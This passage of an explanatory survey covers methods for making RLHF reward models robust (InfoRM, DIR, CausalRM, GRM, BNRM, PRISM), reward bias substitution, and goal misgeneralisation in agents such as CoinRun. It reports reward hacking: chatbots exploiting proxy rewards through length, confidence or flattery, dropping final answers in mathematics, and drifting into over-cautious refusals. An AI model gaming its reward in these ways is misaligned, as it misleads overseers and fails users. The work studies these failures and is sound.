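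Miao and colleagues also cite a theorem that gives a tighter bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss when the summary contains less information. Like the Occam bound, it covers only new data from the training distribution.

### A test with a simulated true reward

The first InfoRM experiments followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human annotators. The gold model ranked pairs of answers to 20,000 instructions. In one version of the data, Miao and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They trained proxy reward models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, then used reinforcement learning to optimise a small chatbot against each one.

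With an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy's score kept rising, and the reversed labels made training much less stable. With InfoRM, both scores rose throughout, with or without the reversed labels. A KL penalty on the chatbot helped the ordinary proxy up to a strength of 0.001, but stronger penalties held back improvement. InfoRM did better than the ordinary proxy at every strength tested. When the chatbot trained on prompts from a different collection, the ordinary proxy's results got much worse, while InfoRM's stayed fairly stable. The experiment therefore covers shifts caused both by optimisation and by a change in prompts.

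This is the strongest evidence for the bottleneck, because the gold score measures what the proxy was supposed to learn. But the simulation favours the bottleneck. If the researchers reversed labels at random, the errors had no pattern to learn, so a compressed summary would leave them out. The simulation also treats any bias in the gold model as part of the true reward, so it can't show whether compression removes a bias that annotators share.

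### Results with human preference data

For the remaining tests, Miao and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on human comparisons that Anthropic collected for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 judged the resulting chatbots' answers, seeing each pair in both orders. On helpfulness prompts, the chatbot trained with InfoRM won 54.5% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 12.0%. On AlpacaFarm, a set of prompts from other sources, it won 45.1% and lost 23.5%. Its lead on AlpacaFarm was much smaller, at 30.3% to 29.2%, against a method that averages the weights of several reward models. The researchers caution that GPT-4's win rates depend on the wording of its instructions.

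Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) present the current version of the method in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, using four base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They measured each reward model's accuracy on four outside benchmarks, without any optimisation. InfoRM was more accurate than the ordinary model in all 16 comparisons, by 0.4 to 6.2 points (2.0 on average). On held-out data from the training source, the difference was at most 0.4 points either way in seven of eight comparisons. A gain mainly on outside data is consistent with compression removing features that work only in the training distribution.

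Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did not find the same gain in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, where they trained InfoRM on the same Anthropic data, starting from Qwen2.5-7B. InfoRM averaged 59.8% across four outside dialogue benchmarks, against 59.7% for an ordinary reward model. It did better on questions about common misconceptions and worse on preferences taken from Reddit posts, where it scored 50.4%, barely above chance.

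### Overoptimised answers as outliers

Compression has a useful side effect. After optimisation against an ordinary reward model, the chatbot's bad answers tend to lie far from its earlier answers in InfoRM's summary space. Miao and colleagues measure how far with the Mahalanobis distance:

D(s) = √( (s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m) )

Here m and Σ are the mean and covariance of the summaries of answers the chatbot gave before reinforcement learning. Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where those answers hardly vary. GPT-4 identified the bad answers by checking for heavy repetition, needless refusals and departures from the question. Across 15 datasets and all four base models, these answers had much larger distances than normal ones. In an ordinary reward model's internal space, outliers were not a reliable sign of a bad answer.

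The researchers use this distance to monitor training by measuring the share of answers that would be improbably distant (p < 0.01) if the earlier summaries followed a normal distribution. With β below 0.1, this share rose sharply late in training on helpfulness prompts, but at 0.1 or above it stayed low. The chatbot's win rate was highest at 0.1, which suggests that compression beyond that point begins to remove useful information.

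They also penalise the distance, so the chatbot maximises r − γD, with γ = 0.1 working best. This penalty is most clearly needed on harmlessness prompts. The table shows InfoRM's wins and losses, as judged by GPT-4, against an ordinary reward model whose chatbot had a KL penalty.

| Base model | InfoRM alone | InfoRM with distance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9% – 28.4% | 42.8% – 16.1% |
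| Mistral 7B | 37.6% – 32.9% | 45.2% – 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.7% – 37.8% | 33.9% – 27.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.1% – 27.3% | 42.1% – 18.8% |

InfoRM alone lost to the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty on two of the four base models, although Miao and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms existing reward modelling methods. With the distance penalty added, InfoRM won on both. On helpfulness prompts, InfoRM alone beat that baseline by a wide margin on all four base models.

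The distance penalty limits how far the chatbot may move from its starting point, as the KL penalty does, but it measures movement in the summary and doesn't restrict the wording. Part of the protection against overoptimisation therefore comes from staying close to familiar answers rather than from a simpler reward. The penalty would also discourage excellent answers of an unfamiliar kind and miss bad answers whose summaries look normal. GPT-4's three criteria don't include flattery or confident falsehoods, so the experiments don't show whether such answers are outliers.

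Miao and colleagues justify the penalty by proving that, if the reward is a weighted sum of the summary's coordinates, r − γD corresponds to planning for the worst reward function the comparisons still allow. The proof assumes that the compared answers came from the same distribution as the starting chatbot's, but in the experiments the chatbot learned from one collection of conversations and the comparisons came from another.

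### Whether predictive cues survive

The main evidence that the bottleneck can remove a spurious feature comes from answer length. Miao and colleagues tracked the average length of answers on 12 datasets during training and found that chatbots optimised against InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than those optimised against an ordinary reward model. The InfoRM chatbots also refused harmless requests less often. These results are consistent with the invented example, where the length cue is weak and the penalty for storing it outweighs the improvement in prediction, but they don't show what happens when the cue is strong.

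Yang and colleagues tested a strong spurious cue by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. If the additions were independent, the phrase appeared in only one of the two answers in 68% of pairs, and in 94% of those it was in the preferred answer. In the test data, it appeared equally often in preferred and rejected answers. The table shows accuracy on held-out Anthropic data for models trained with and without the phrase. Models trained with it were tested on data that included it, and the others on data that did not.

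| Reward model | Without phrase | With phrase | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6% | 59.2% | 11.4 |
| InfoRM | 70.8% | 66.8% | 4.0 |

The cue survived compression but did about a third as much damage. This is better than we would expect from the simple argument, since the benefit of storing such a strong cue would outweigh the penalty even at β = 0.2. One possible reason is that the answers' content predicts many of the same picks, so the phrase adds less information. The phrase was also the same every time, and a cue that takes many forms could be harder to suppress.

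### An intended feature that compression lost

InfoRM did much worse on mathematics. Yang and colleagues trained models to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones, then optimised a 7-billion-parameter chatbot against each reward model. They graded the chatbot's final answers with an answer key rather than a language model.

| Reward model | Familiar problem sets | New problem sets |
|---|---|---|
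| None (starting chatbot) | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 48.0% | 49.9% |

Before optimisation, InfoRM ranked solutions from the new problem sets correctly 82.5% of the time, half a percentage point below the ordinary reward model. During optimisation, the scores InfoRM gave the chatbot's solutions kept rising, while the chatbot stopped more and more often before stating a final answer in the required format.

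A further test suggests why. When the researchers took correct solutions and changed only the final answer to a wrong one, the reward fell in 65.0% of cases with the ordinary reward model but in only 29.1% with InfoRM. When they corrected a wrong final answer, InfoRM's reward rose in 27.6% of cases. The correctness of the final answer decided every training label, so the answer was not a rare feature. But whole solutions also differ in style and layout, and if those cues predict correctness using little information, a compressed summary can rely on them and drop the answer itself.

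The result is limited because Yang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and took β = 0.1 from dialogue experiments without retuning it for mathematics. A smaller β might have kept the final answer. They also did not test the distance penalty, which might have caught the truncated solutions. Even so, ranking accuracy gave little indication of the failure, as in the robot simulations.

### Removing information about named biases

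If general compression can't be trusted to remove a particular bias, a designer can target that bias directly. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, make this case against InfoRM, whose objective has no term for any specific bias. Their method, DIR, maximises

I(pick; answers) − λ · I(pick; b)

where "pick" is the reward model's prediction and b is a known attribute of the pair, such as which answer is longer. The first term again leads to the Bradley–Terry loss. For the second, a small extra network tries to predict b from the reward model's internal representation of the two answers. DIR compares the log-probability that this network gives to each pair's own b with the average it gives to the values of b from other pairs. The difference estimates an upper bound on the information about b, and training alternates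 between improving the predictor and changing the reward model to lower the estimate.

The bound can be loose. Suppose b has two equally common values, and the predictor is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident. The representation then contains 0.53 bits of information about b, but the estimate is 1.27 bits. Both are zero when the predictor can do no better than guess.

Earlier methods penalised the linear correlation between reward and length, which misses some biases. A reward that peaks at medium length and falls off equally on both sides can depend heavily on length without being linearly correlated with it, and mutual information detects this dependence. Li and colleagues tested DIR on biases involving length, flattery and formatting, and report that it reduced all three and outperformed earlier debiasing methods on tests of both reward models and chatbots.

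Somebody has to specify the bias first. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that comparisons alone cannot supply this kind of information. The specification can also be too broad. Li and colleagues point out that people usually prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer. Even a perfect reward for detail would therefore carry some information about length, and a large λ would penalise that reward.

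### Splitting the representation in two

Yang and colleagues try to avoid naming biases. Their method, CausalRM, divides the summary into a "causal" part of 128 numbers, which alone determines the reward, and a "non-causal" part of 512 numbers for everything else. Both parts have a KL penalty like InfoRM's. Two further terms govern the split:

- A reconstruction term requires the two parts together to reproduce the language model's original representation of the answer.
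- An adversarial term trains a second scoring layer to predict the picks from the non-causal part. The encoder receives that layer's gradient with the sign reversed, so it learns to remove whatever helps the prediction.

CausalRM ranked answers more accurately than an ordinary reward model on new mathematics sets (85.6% against 83.0%) and new dialogue sets (62.3% against 59.7%). The chatbot trained with CausalRM answered 89.6% of problems in the new mathematics sets correctly. On new dialogue prompts, the language model Qwen3-Max preferred this chatbot's answers in 51.3% of cases and those of a chatbot trained with an ordinary reward model in 16.1%. Two other language-model judges also preferred the CausalRM chatbot's answers more often. With the planted phrase, CausalRM's accuracy on held-out Anthropic data fell by only 1.7 points. When the researchers changed a correct final answer to a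 wrong one, CausalRM gave the altered answer a lower reward 86.1% of the time.

These results are good, but the design gives no reason to expect the first part to be causal. If annotators favour long answers, length predicts their choices, so the reversed gradient pushes information about length out of the non-causal part. The reconstruction term still requires the model to keep that information, which favours putting it in the part that sets the reward. Yang and colleagues prove that one can recover the causal part under certain conditions, including that the data come from several environments in which the spurious features vary and that the learned part doesn't depend on the environment. The training loss has no term that enforces this independence, and they acknowledge that finding true causes from preference data alone remains an open problem.

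Judging by their own ablations, much of the improvement comes from compression. With the planted phrase, removing the adversarial term lowered accuracy on held-out Anthropic data from 70.6% to 67.3%, and removing both KL penalties lowered it to 46.0%. The last figure is below chance, so training may simply have failed.

Different compression strengths also complicate the comparison with InfoRM. CausalRM's KL penalties have a weight of 0.001, while the InfoRM baseline used 0.1. CausalRM's accuracy in mathematics declined when the weight on the causal part reached 0.01. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to the split, but their version of CausalRM without the split has exactly the same accuracies as the InfoRM baseline on every mathematics set, which suggests that it used the stronger penalty too. Some of CausalRM's advantage in mathematics may therefore come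 from a penalty weight a hundred times smaller.

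## Other regularisers for language-model reward models, and biases that reappear

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, and training on preferences can damage what that model learned in pretraining. A bottleneck doesn't prevent this damage, because it limits only the information that reaches the final score. An earlier regulariser was designed to prevent it.

### Keeping the base model's abilities

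A language model converts a text into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and an output layer uses these numbers to predict the next token. To make a reward model, developers normally swap that layer for a new one that outputs a score. The new layer starts with random weights, so its first corrections to the rest of the network are partly random too and can distort useful features. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the old layer alongside the new one. Their method, GRM, minimises

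(1 − α) · reward loss + α · text loss

The reward loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. In the version that worked best, the text loss falls when the old layer assigns the preferred answers a higher probability. Both layers take the same hidden state as input, so that state must remain useful for generating text.

The text loss comes from a hypothetical adversarial objective that trains the reward model against the policy that best exploits it. That policy has a known formula, and substituting it into the objective gives the reward loss plus text losses. In the derivation, the reward determines the policy exactly. GRM loosens this link by giving the policy its own output layer, so the derivation motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it is robust to the worst-case policy.

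The table shows accuracy for reward models built on Gemma 2B. The first test uses held-out data from the training source, and the other two use outside data.

| Method | Comparisons | Held-out data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring layer only | 400,000 | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary | 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Ensemble of three | 400,000 | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
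| GRM | 400,000 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| Scoring layer only | 40,000 | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| Ordinary | 40,000 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Ensemble of three | 40,000 | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| GRM | 40,000 | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

On both outside tests, GRM trained on 40,000 comparisons beat the ordinary model trained on 400,000. Its advantage was less consistent on RewardBench, a broader benchmark. With a Mistral 7B base model and 40,000 comparisons, GRM scored 78.4 and the ordinary model 68.2. With Gemma 2B and 400,000 comparisons, GRM scored 70.8, slightly below the ensemble's 71.0.

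GRM also held up when policies were optimised against it and a gold reward model scored the results. When the Mistral-based proxies chose the best of up to 405 answers, the gold score rose by about 1.5 with GRM and 0.5 with the ordinary proxy. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score soon began to fall with the ordinary proxy but kept rising with GRM. GRM still did well after Yang and colleagues reversed a random quarter of the labels. But the gold model was also a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, so a penalty that kept a Mistral proxy near its starting point may also have kept it near the gold model. Yang and colleagues did not test reward models above 10 billion parameters.

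GRM favours rewards that the model can compute from features it also uses to generate text, rather than shorter reward functions. This is loosely a preference for small changes to the base model. Training only the scoring layer, the smallest change, gave the worst accuracy. The gap on HHH-Alignment between that model and the ordinary one shrank from 7.0 points to 1.7 with a tenth of the training data, which fits the two-part code's preference for simpler models when data are scarce. Generating text also requires representing length and tone, so GRM doesn't push the reward model to discard spurious features of that kind.

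### Rewards built from a few factors

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, penalise the structure of the reward more directly. Their model, BNRM, computes

r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

Each θ is the strength of a factor in one answer, and each Φ is the factor's weight, which is the same for all answers. None of these numbers can be negative. If θ = (2, 0, 0.5) and Φ = (1.5, 0.8, 0), the reward is 2 × 1.5 = 3, because the second factor is absent from this answer and the third has no weight.

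Training treats both sets of numbers as uncertain and maximises

average log P(picks) − η [ KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ)) + KL(q(Φ) ‖ p(Φ)) ]

where q is the model's estimate and p is a prior that favours values near zero. The penalty on θ makes each answer use few factors (local sparsity), and the penalty on Φ keeps few factors overall (global sparsity).

BNRM applies the θ penalty to every answer, as an information bottleneck does, and the Φ penalty once, to the rule, as in a two-part code. With η = 1, the negative of the whole objective can serve as a code length for the picks. BNRM is therefore closer to a description-length penalty than most language-model methods are, although it does not penalise the billions of weights in the network that computes θ.

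Duan and colleagues report less overoptimisation and better results under distribution shift. They credit global sparsity with suppressing spurious correlations, but a preference for length needs only one factor, and the prior treats that factor like any other. Because the model also bans negative numbers, a factor can only add to the reward, so the model must represent a dangerous error as the absence of a good factor. If 99 answers in 100 are free of such errors, that factor is active in almost all of them, which a sparse prior discourages.

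### Invariance to several shortcuts

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, start from the idea that a reward should stay the same when an edit changes only an answer's length, tone or flattery. They model such edits as a mathematical group, in which every edit has an exact inverse. This is a rough idealisation, since lengthening a shortened answer can't restore what the cut removed.

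Their method, PRISM, needs a list of shortcuts. For each shortcut j, a simple rule or a language-model judge computes a feature f_j of every answer. The similarity of the preferred answer w and the rejected answer l is then

k = Σ α_j exp( −‖f_j(w) − f_j(l)‖² / ω_j² )

where the α_j add up to 1 and each ω_j sets how quickly similarity falls. If the answers match on every shortcut, k is 1, and if they differ greatly, it approaches 0. Training minimises the average of

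−log σ( r(w) − r(l) − λ₁k ) + λ₂ Σ corr(r, f_j)²

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the Bradley–Terry curve and the second term uses correlations within each training batch.

The first term requires a larger difference in reward when the answers have similar shortcut features. If the preferred answer's reward is 1 higher and λ₁ = 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward difference has magnitude 0.27 for a pair with very different features and 0.50 for a matched pair. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs in which the shortcuts can't explain the preference. The second term penalises only linear correlation, so it can miss other kinds of dependence that DIR's penalty detects.

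Ye and colleagues report that reward models trained with PRISM are more accurate on several outside datasets, and that chatbots trained with those reward models rely less on shortcuts. Like DIR, PRISM can address several biases at once, but someone has to specify them first.

### Sparsity as a sign of reliability

Some researchers use sparsity to estimate how far to trust a finished reward model. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Generalization for Compute-Aware Test-Time Reasoning*, study process reward models, which score each step of a worked solution so that a search procedure can choose among candidates. For a trained model φ and n labelled examples, they bound the gap between error on new data and error in training by

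√( [ ln(1/P(φ)) + ln(n/δ) ] / (2(n − 1)) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. P(φ) is the probability that a prior gave this model before training. Under a simplicity prior, ln(1/P(φ)) is the description length times ln 2, so this is a relative of the Occam bound that allows training errors.

The bound is useful only with a very informative prior. If a model has 7 billion 16-bit parameters and the prior treats every setting as equally likely, 800,000 labelled steps give a bound of about 220 on the gap, although the error can't exceed 1. The bound also assumes independent examples from one distribution, but steps in the same solution depend on one another, and a search selects high-scoring steps.

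A developer can't observe a reward model's error on new problems during use, so Song and colleagues use the sparsity of its parameters as a proxy. They feed the sparsity and the candidates' scores to a controller, which adjusts how many solutions the search generates and keeps. The controller outperformed other search methods on two mathematics benchmarks. But each trained reward model has a fixed sparsity, which also identifies the model, so the controller could have learned what works with each one.

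The reward models came from four earlier works. With four models, a correlation between sparsity and error must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even if sparsity were unrelated to error, ranking four models by sparsity would match their ranking by error one time in 24. Models from different works can also differ in their training data and base model. A better test would be to make one model sparser in several steps and measure its error after each step.

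### Larger reward models

In their 2022 work on scaling laws, Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models gave better gold scores. Their best-of-n formula for the gold score is d(a − b·d), where d is the distance the policy has moved from its starting point. Halving b doubles both the highest gold score and the distance the policy can move before the score starts to fall.

Later comparisons of model size are less systematic. In the GRM tests, an ordinary reward model based on Mistral 7B beat one based on Gemma 2B on RewardBench by 8.1 points when both were trained on 400,000 preference pairs, and by 3.7 points with 40,000. The two base models come from different developers, so size is only one possible cause. A GRM with 8 billion parameters scored 87.0, while another reward model with 34 billion scored 82.7.

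*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) includes a cleaner comparison, though they didn't design it as a test of size. Two Skywork reward models from the Qwen3 family each selected the best of 64 answers from a small chatbot. On school mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's selections were correct 71.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Both models mildly favoured longer answers, to almost the same degree. Among answers to the same open-ended prompt, the correlation between score and length was 0.065 for the larger model and 0.088 for the smaller.

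A preference for short descriptions can favour a large model over a small one. Suppose a developer wants to send a reward function to a colleague who already has the same base model. The developer only needs to send the changes to that model. A large model may already have a feature that tracks whether a proof is valid, so the changes could be little more than a pointer to it. With a small model that lacks the feature, the developer would have to send most of a proof checker. The comparison leaves out the length of the base model, just as the comparison of checklists left out the length of the judge.

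This also helps explain why larger networks sometimes did worse in the robot simulations, where the extra units came without pretrained knowledge. But pretraining can also shorten the descriptions of spurious rewards, so a larger model becomes more robust only if the description of the intended reward shortens by more.

### When one bias replaces another

Removing a bias from the reward model doesn't remove the pressure to exploit whatever other biases it has. Lamparth and colleagues call the resulting failure reward bias substitution. To demonstrate it, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama chatbot by reinforcement learning on

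reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

They used three values of λ and four training runs for each. TriviaQA asks factual questions without answer options, and the chatbot also states how confident it is in each answer.

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
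| Confidence on TriviaQA | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Answers became shorter, as intended, but the chatbot became less accurate and more confident. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence roughly unchanged, so the penalty caused both changes. Both were statistically significant at λ = 8, though the 95% interval for the 41% figure runs from 29% to 52%. The chatbot showed no consistent change on a standard test of whether it abandons correct answers when a user objects.

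Lamparth and colleagues explain that a penalty on length would push the chatbot towards short, confident answers, because hedging takes words and other studies have found that reward models favour confidence. This is plausible, but the experiment shows the harm more clearly than its cause. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, 15 of which came from lower accuracy. The researchers did not test whether the chatbot's final answers earned more reward for sounding confident, or whether it refused more questions. They also used only one chatbot, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

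Other evidence makes substitution more believable. The paper notes that Miao and colleagues had tried the same kind of length penalty with other models, and that those chatbots drifted towards over-cautious refusals. It also cites an independent audit of the experiment's reward model. Of the 17 attributes tested, the reward model gave higher scores for 10 that a strong language-model judge marked down, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. An optimiser that can no longer gain from length can still exploit these attributes.

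### Why fixed tests miss the problem

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the intended reward. Suppose a proxy adds up length, confidence and quality, but people want only quality. Each feature starts with mean 0 and variance 1 in the chatbot's answers, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β = 1 raises each feature's mean by the sum of its correlations with the features in the proxy. If length is then removed from the proxy, mean confidence and mean quality each fall by that feature's correlation with length, or rise if the correlation is negative.

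| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The same correction succeeds in the first row, helps but strengthens another bias in the second, does harm while strengthening that bias in the third, and removes useful information in the fourth. The correlations come from the chatbot, so a benchmark made of other answers gives the same result in all four cases. In the paper's version of the example, length and confidence are positively correlated in the middle two rows, so the second bias weakens, but the paper's definition still counts any change in another spurious feature as redirection. The table here reverses the sign of that correlation so that one bias replaces another, and the proof still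 holds.

The theorem is about what can happen, but benchmark scores are still informative in practice. The paper cites a study in which Wen and colleagues compared ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. Higher benchmark accuracy tended to go with lower regret, with a rank correlation of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under reinforcement learning.

A test of published corrections shows a milder form of the problem. One method, by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Across five reward models, this cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when measured over all answers. But best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the average rose from 0.103 to 0.116. Most of the corrected models now tended to score shorter answers higher. On open-ended prompts, the correction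 led to slightly better selected answers for two models, slightly worse ones for two and about equally good ones for the fifth. A second method, from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, removes a direction linked to length from the reward model's internal representation. It helped four of the five models and hurt one.

### The proposed remedy

To catch substitution, Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each corrected reward model on the answers it leads a chatbot to produce:

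1. Optimise a chatbot against the reward model before and after the correction, using best-of-n or a short run of reinforcement learning.
2. Measure the change in true quality, and in biases the correction did not target, including at least length, confidence and flattery.
3. Repeat the test with a chatbot from a different family.
4. Report how much the correction changed the spread of the rewards.
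5. If quality falls, try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them helps, the original went too far, and if none does, it removed something useful.

They prove that the first two measurements are enough to distinguish the outcomes if the list of spurious features is complete. In practice, a developer can establish only that none of the listed biases grew. The researchers examined 30 published works on reducing bias and found none that reported all the necessary evidence. PRISM, for instance, brought the correlations with three shortcuts close to zero, but its developers did not measure whether correlations with other shortcuts grew.

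### Whether general penalties escape the problem

General simplicity penalties avoid the mistake of penalising only length, because they don't target a single bias. But a chatbot can still exploit any spurious feature that the penalty leaves in the reward model. Suppose four features always appear together in the training comparisons, and any weights that add up to 1 fit equally well. Penalising the number of non-zero weights puts all the weight on one feature, while penalising squared weights gives each feature a weight of 0.25.

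The chatbot can vary the four features separately. If they are independent in its answers and β = 0.5, the sparse reward raises its one feature by 2 standard deviations, while the other reward raises all four by 0.5. If people want only one of the four, neither penalty can identify which. The sparse reward then produces a large improvement if it happens to use that feature and none if it uses a spurious one. The other reward guarantees a small improvement but also strengthens three biases.

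Compression may work better on biases that share an internal representation. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Beigi and colleagues found that exploits based on length and flattery occupy nearly the same region inside a reward model, and that training a chatbot to use one increased the other. A compressed summary that dropped this region might reduce both. But compression can also cause new failures, as when chatbots optimised against InfoRM on mathematics increasingly omitted their final answers.

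The best policy under a KL penalty weights each answer by e^(r/β), so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β. A regulariser that shrinks the spread of the rewards can therefore seem to prevent overoptimisation merely because the chatbot moves less from its starting policy. Best-of-n depends only on how the answers are ranked, so this effect can't explain GRM's best-of-n results.

### Reward error and sampling error

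Suppose a developer tests a finished chatbot on m new prompts, using a learned reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score can differ from the chatbot's true quality for two reasons, and the total difference is at most

reward error + sampling error

Sampling error arises because the test covers only some prompts. With 95% probability, it is at most √(ln 40 / (2m)) for m prompts, which is 0.043 for 1,000 prompts and 0.0043 for 100,000. Reward error is the average difference between the learned and intended rewards on the chatbot's own answers, and testing more prompts doesn't reduce it.

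If optimisation makes no answer more than K times as likely, an average error of ε on the starting chatbot's answers can grow to at most Kε, as with the Occam bound under a mild shift. For the best policy under a KL penalty, K is at most e^(1/β). With ε = 0.01, this limits the reward error to 0.027 when β = 1, but when β = 0.1, K can be as large as 22,026 and the bound is useless.

Description-length bounds, like the one from Song and colleagues, can help limit ε on the training distribution, but they don't limit K. Halving the reward range would lower the maximum K at β = 0.1 from 22,026 to 148, which is still too high for a useful guarantee at this ε. Halving the range would also weaken the chatbot's incentive to find better answers.

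## Which goals trained agents pursue when several fit their training

Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward function is correct. For example, the agent in the corridor could learn to press right instead of heading for the charger.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning and defined it formally. Their definition compares two descriptions of a system, as an agent and as a device, following Orseau and colleagues. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment but the agent description still explains its behaviour better than the device description. In a small grid world, this test assigned a 99.99% probability of being an agent to a policy that walked to the goal's old location, and 7% to a policy that got stuck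 when its starting point moved, which is a failure of capability. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must still be capable of achieving the intended goal. Under both definitions, a goal is a description of behaviour, and the network need not contain any representation of it.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which is the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

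Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made this failure much rarer, and more randomisation reduced it further.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such an agent represents the coin internally. Trinh and colleagues trained a second policy on the test levels to decide when an expert should take over. When given the screen, this policy called the expert 11.4% of the time with the coin present and never with the coin absent. When it received only the first agent's internal features, it called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with the coin absent, mostly near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the features do not represent the coin at all. That is plausible, since recognising the coin brought no extra reward in training. But Langosco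 and colleagues' agents collected misplaced coins more often than they would have by accident, so some agents may still represent the coin to some extent.

The agents could have learned to go right or to reach the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent walked through it and kept going in all 114 runs in which it got that far. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, had learned a different proxy from the same reward. It valued positions just before the wall most highly, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to its estimates.

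### Shields after the monsters have gone

In the basic CoinRun experiment, the coin was at the end of every training level, so the agent had no information to tell the two apart. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that did have relevant information. In their grid world, an apple is worth 1 point and a collision with a monster costs 1 point. A shield earns no points, but it destroys the next monster that hits the agent. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain, then apples.

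One agent was trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and then tested on 200-step episodes. In the test it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though in training it had gained points for eating apples and never for collecting shields. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which sometimes continued after the monsters were gone, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

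The 25-step agent failed partially, ending up somewhere between always pursuing shields and pursuing them only when they were useful.

### Whether the simplest goal wins

Agents in both experiments seem to have pursued the simpler goal, in the sense of the one that is shorter to describe, because "go right" leaves out the coin and "collect shields and apples" leaves out the condition about monsters. A goal can also be simple because a network learns it early or because it offers frequent successes, and a goal can have one of these three properties without the others.

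The shield example is the best evidence for the idea that agents favour goals with short descriptions, since the learned goal is close to the intended one with a clause removed. But the agent had hardly any experience of steps without monsters, so leaving out the clause barely reduced its reward in training. Nobody measured the description length of either goal.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues suggests that the length of a goal's description does not always determine which goal an agent pursues. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. "Reach the yellow thing" and "reach the line" are about equally short, so the preference for colour must come from how the network processes images.

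Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, then watched them choose between pairs of other objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour, crosses attracted agents most, and black had the least effect. The choices were coherent. For 90% of the pairs held out from the fitting, one score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often.

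Brown and Young explain such choices with a small model. An object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises those values until their sum reaches a target, and more salient features gain value faster. Suppose the target is 5 and shape gains value four times as fast as colour. Training on a red cross then gives "cross" a value of 4 and "red" a value of 1. If the agent is then offered a black cross and a red ring and picks one of them, it picks the cross 95% of the time.

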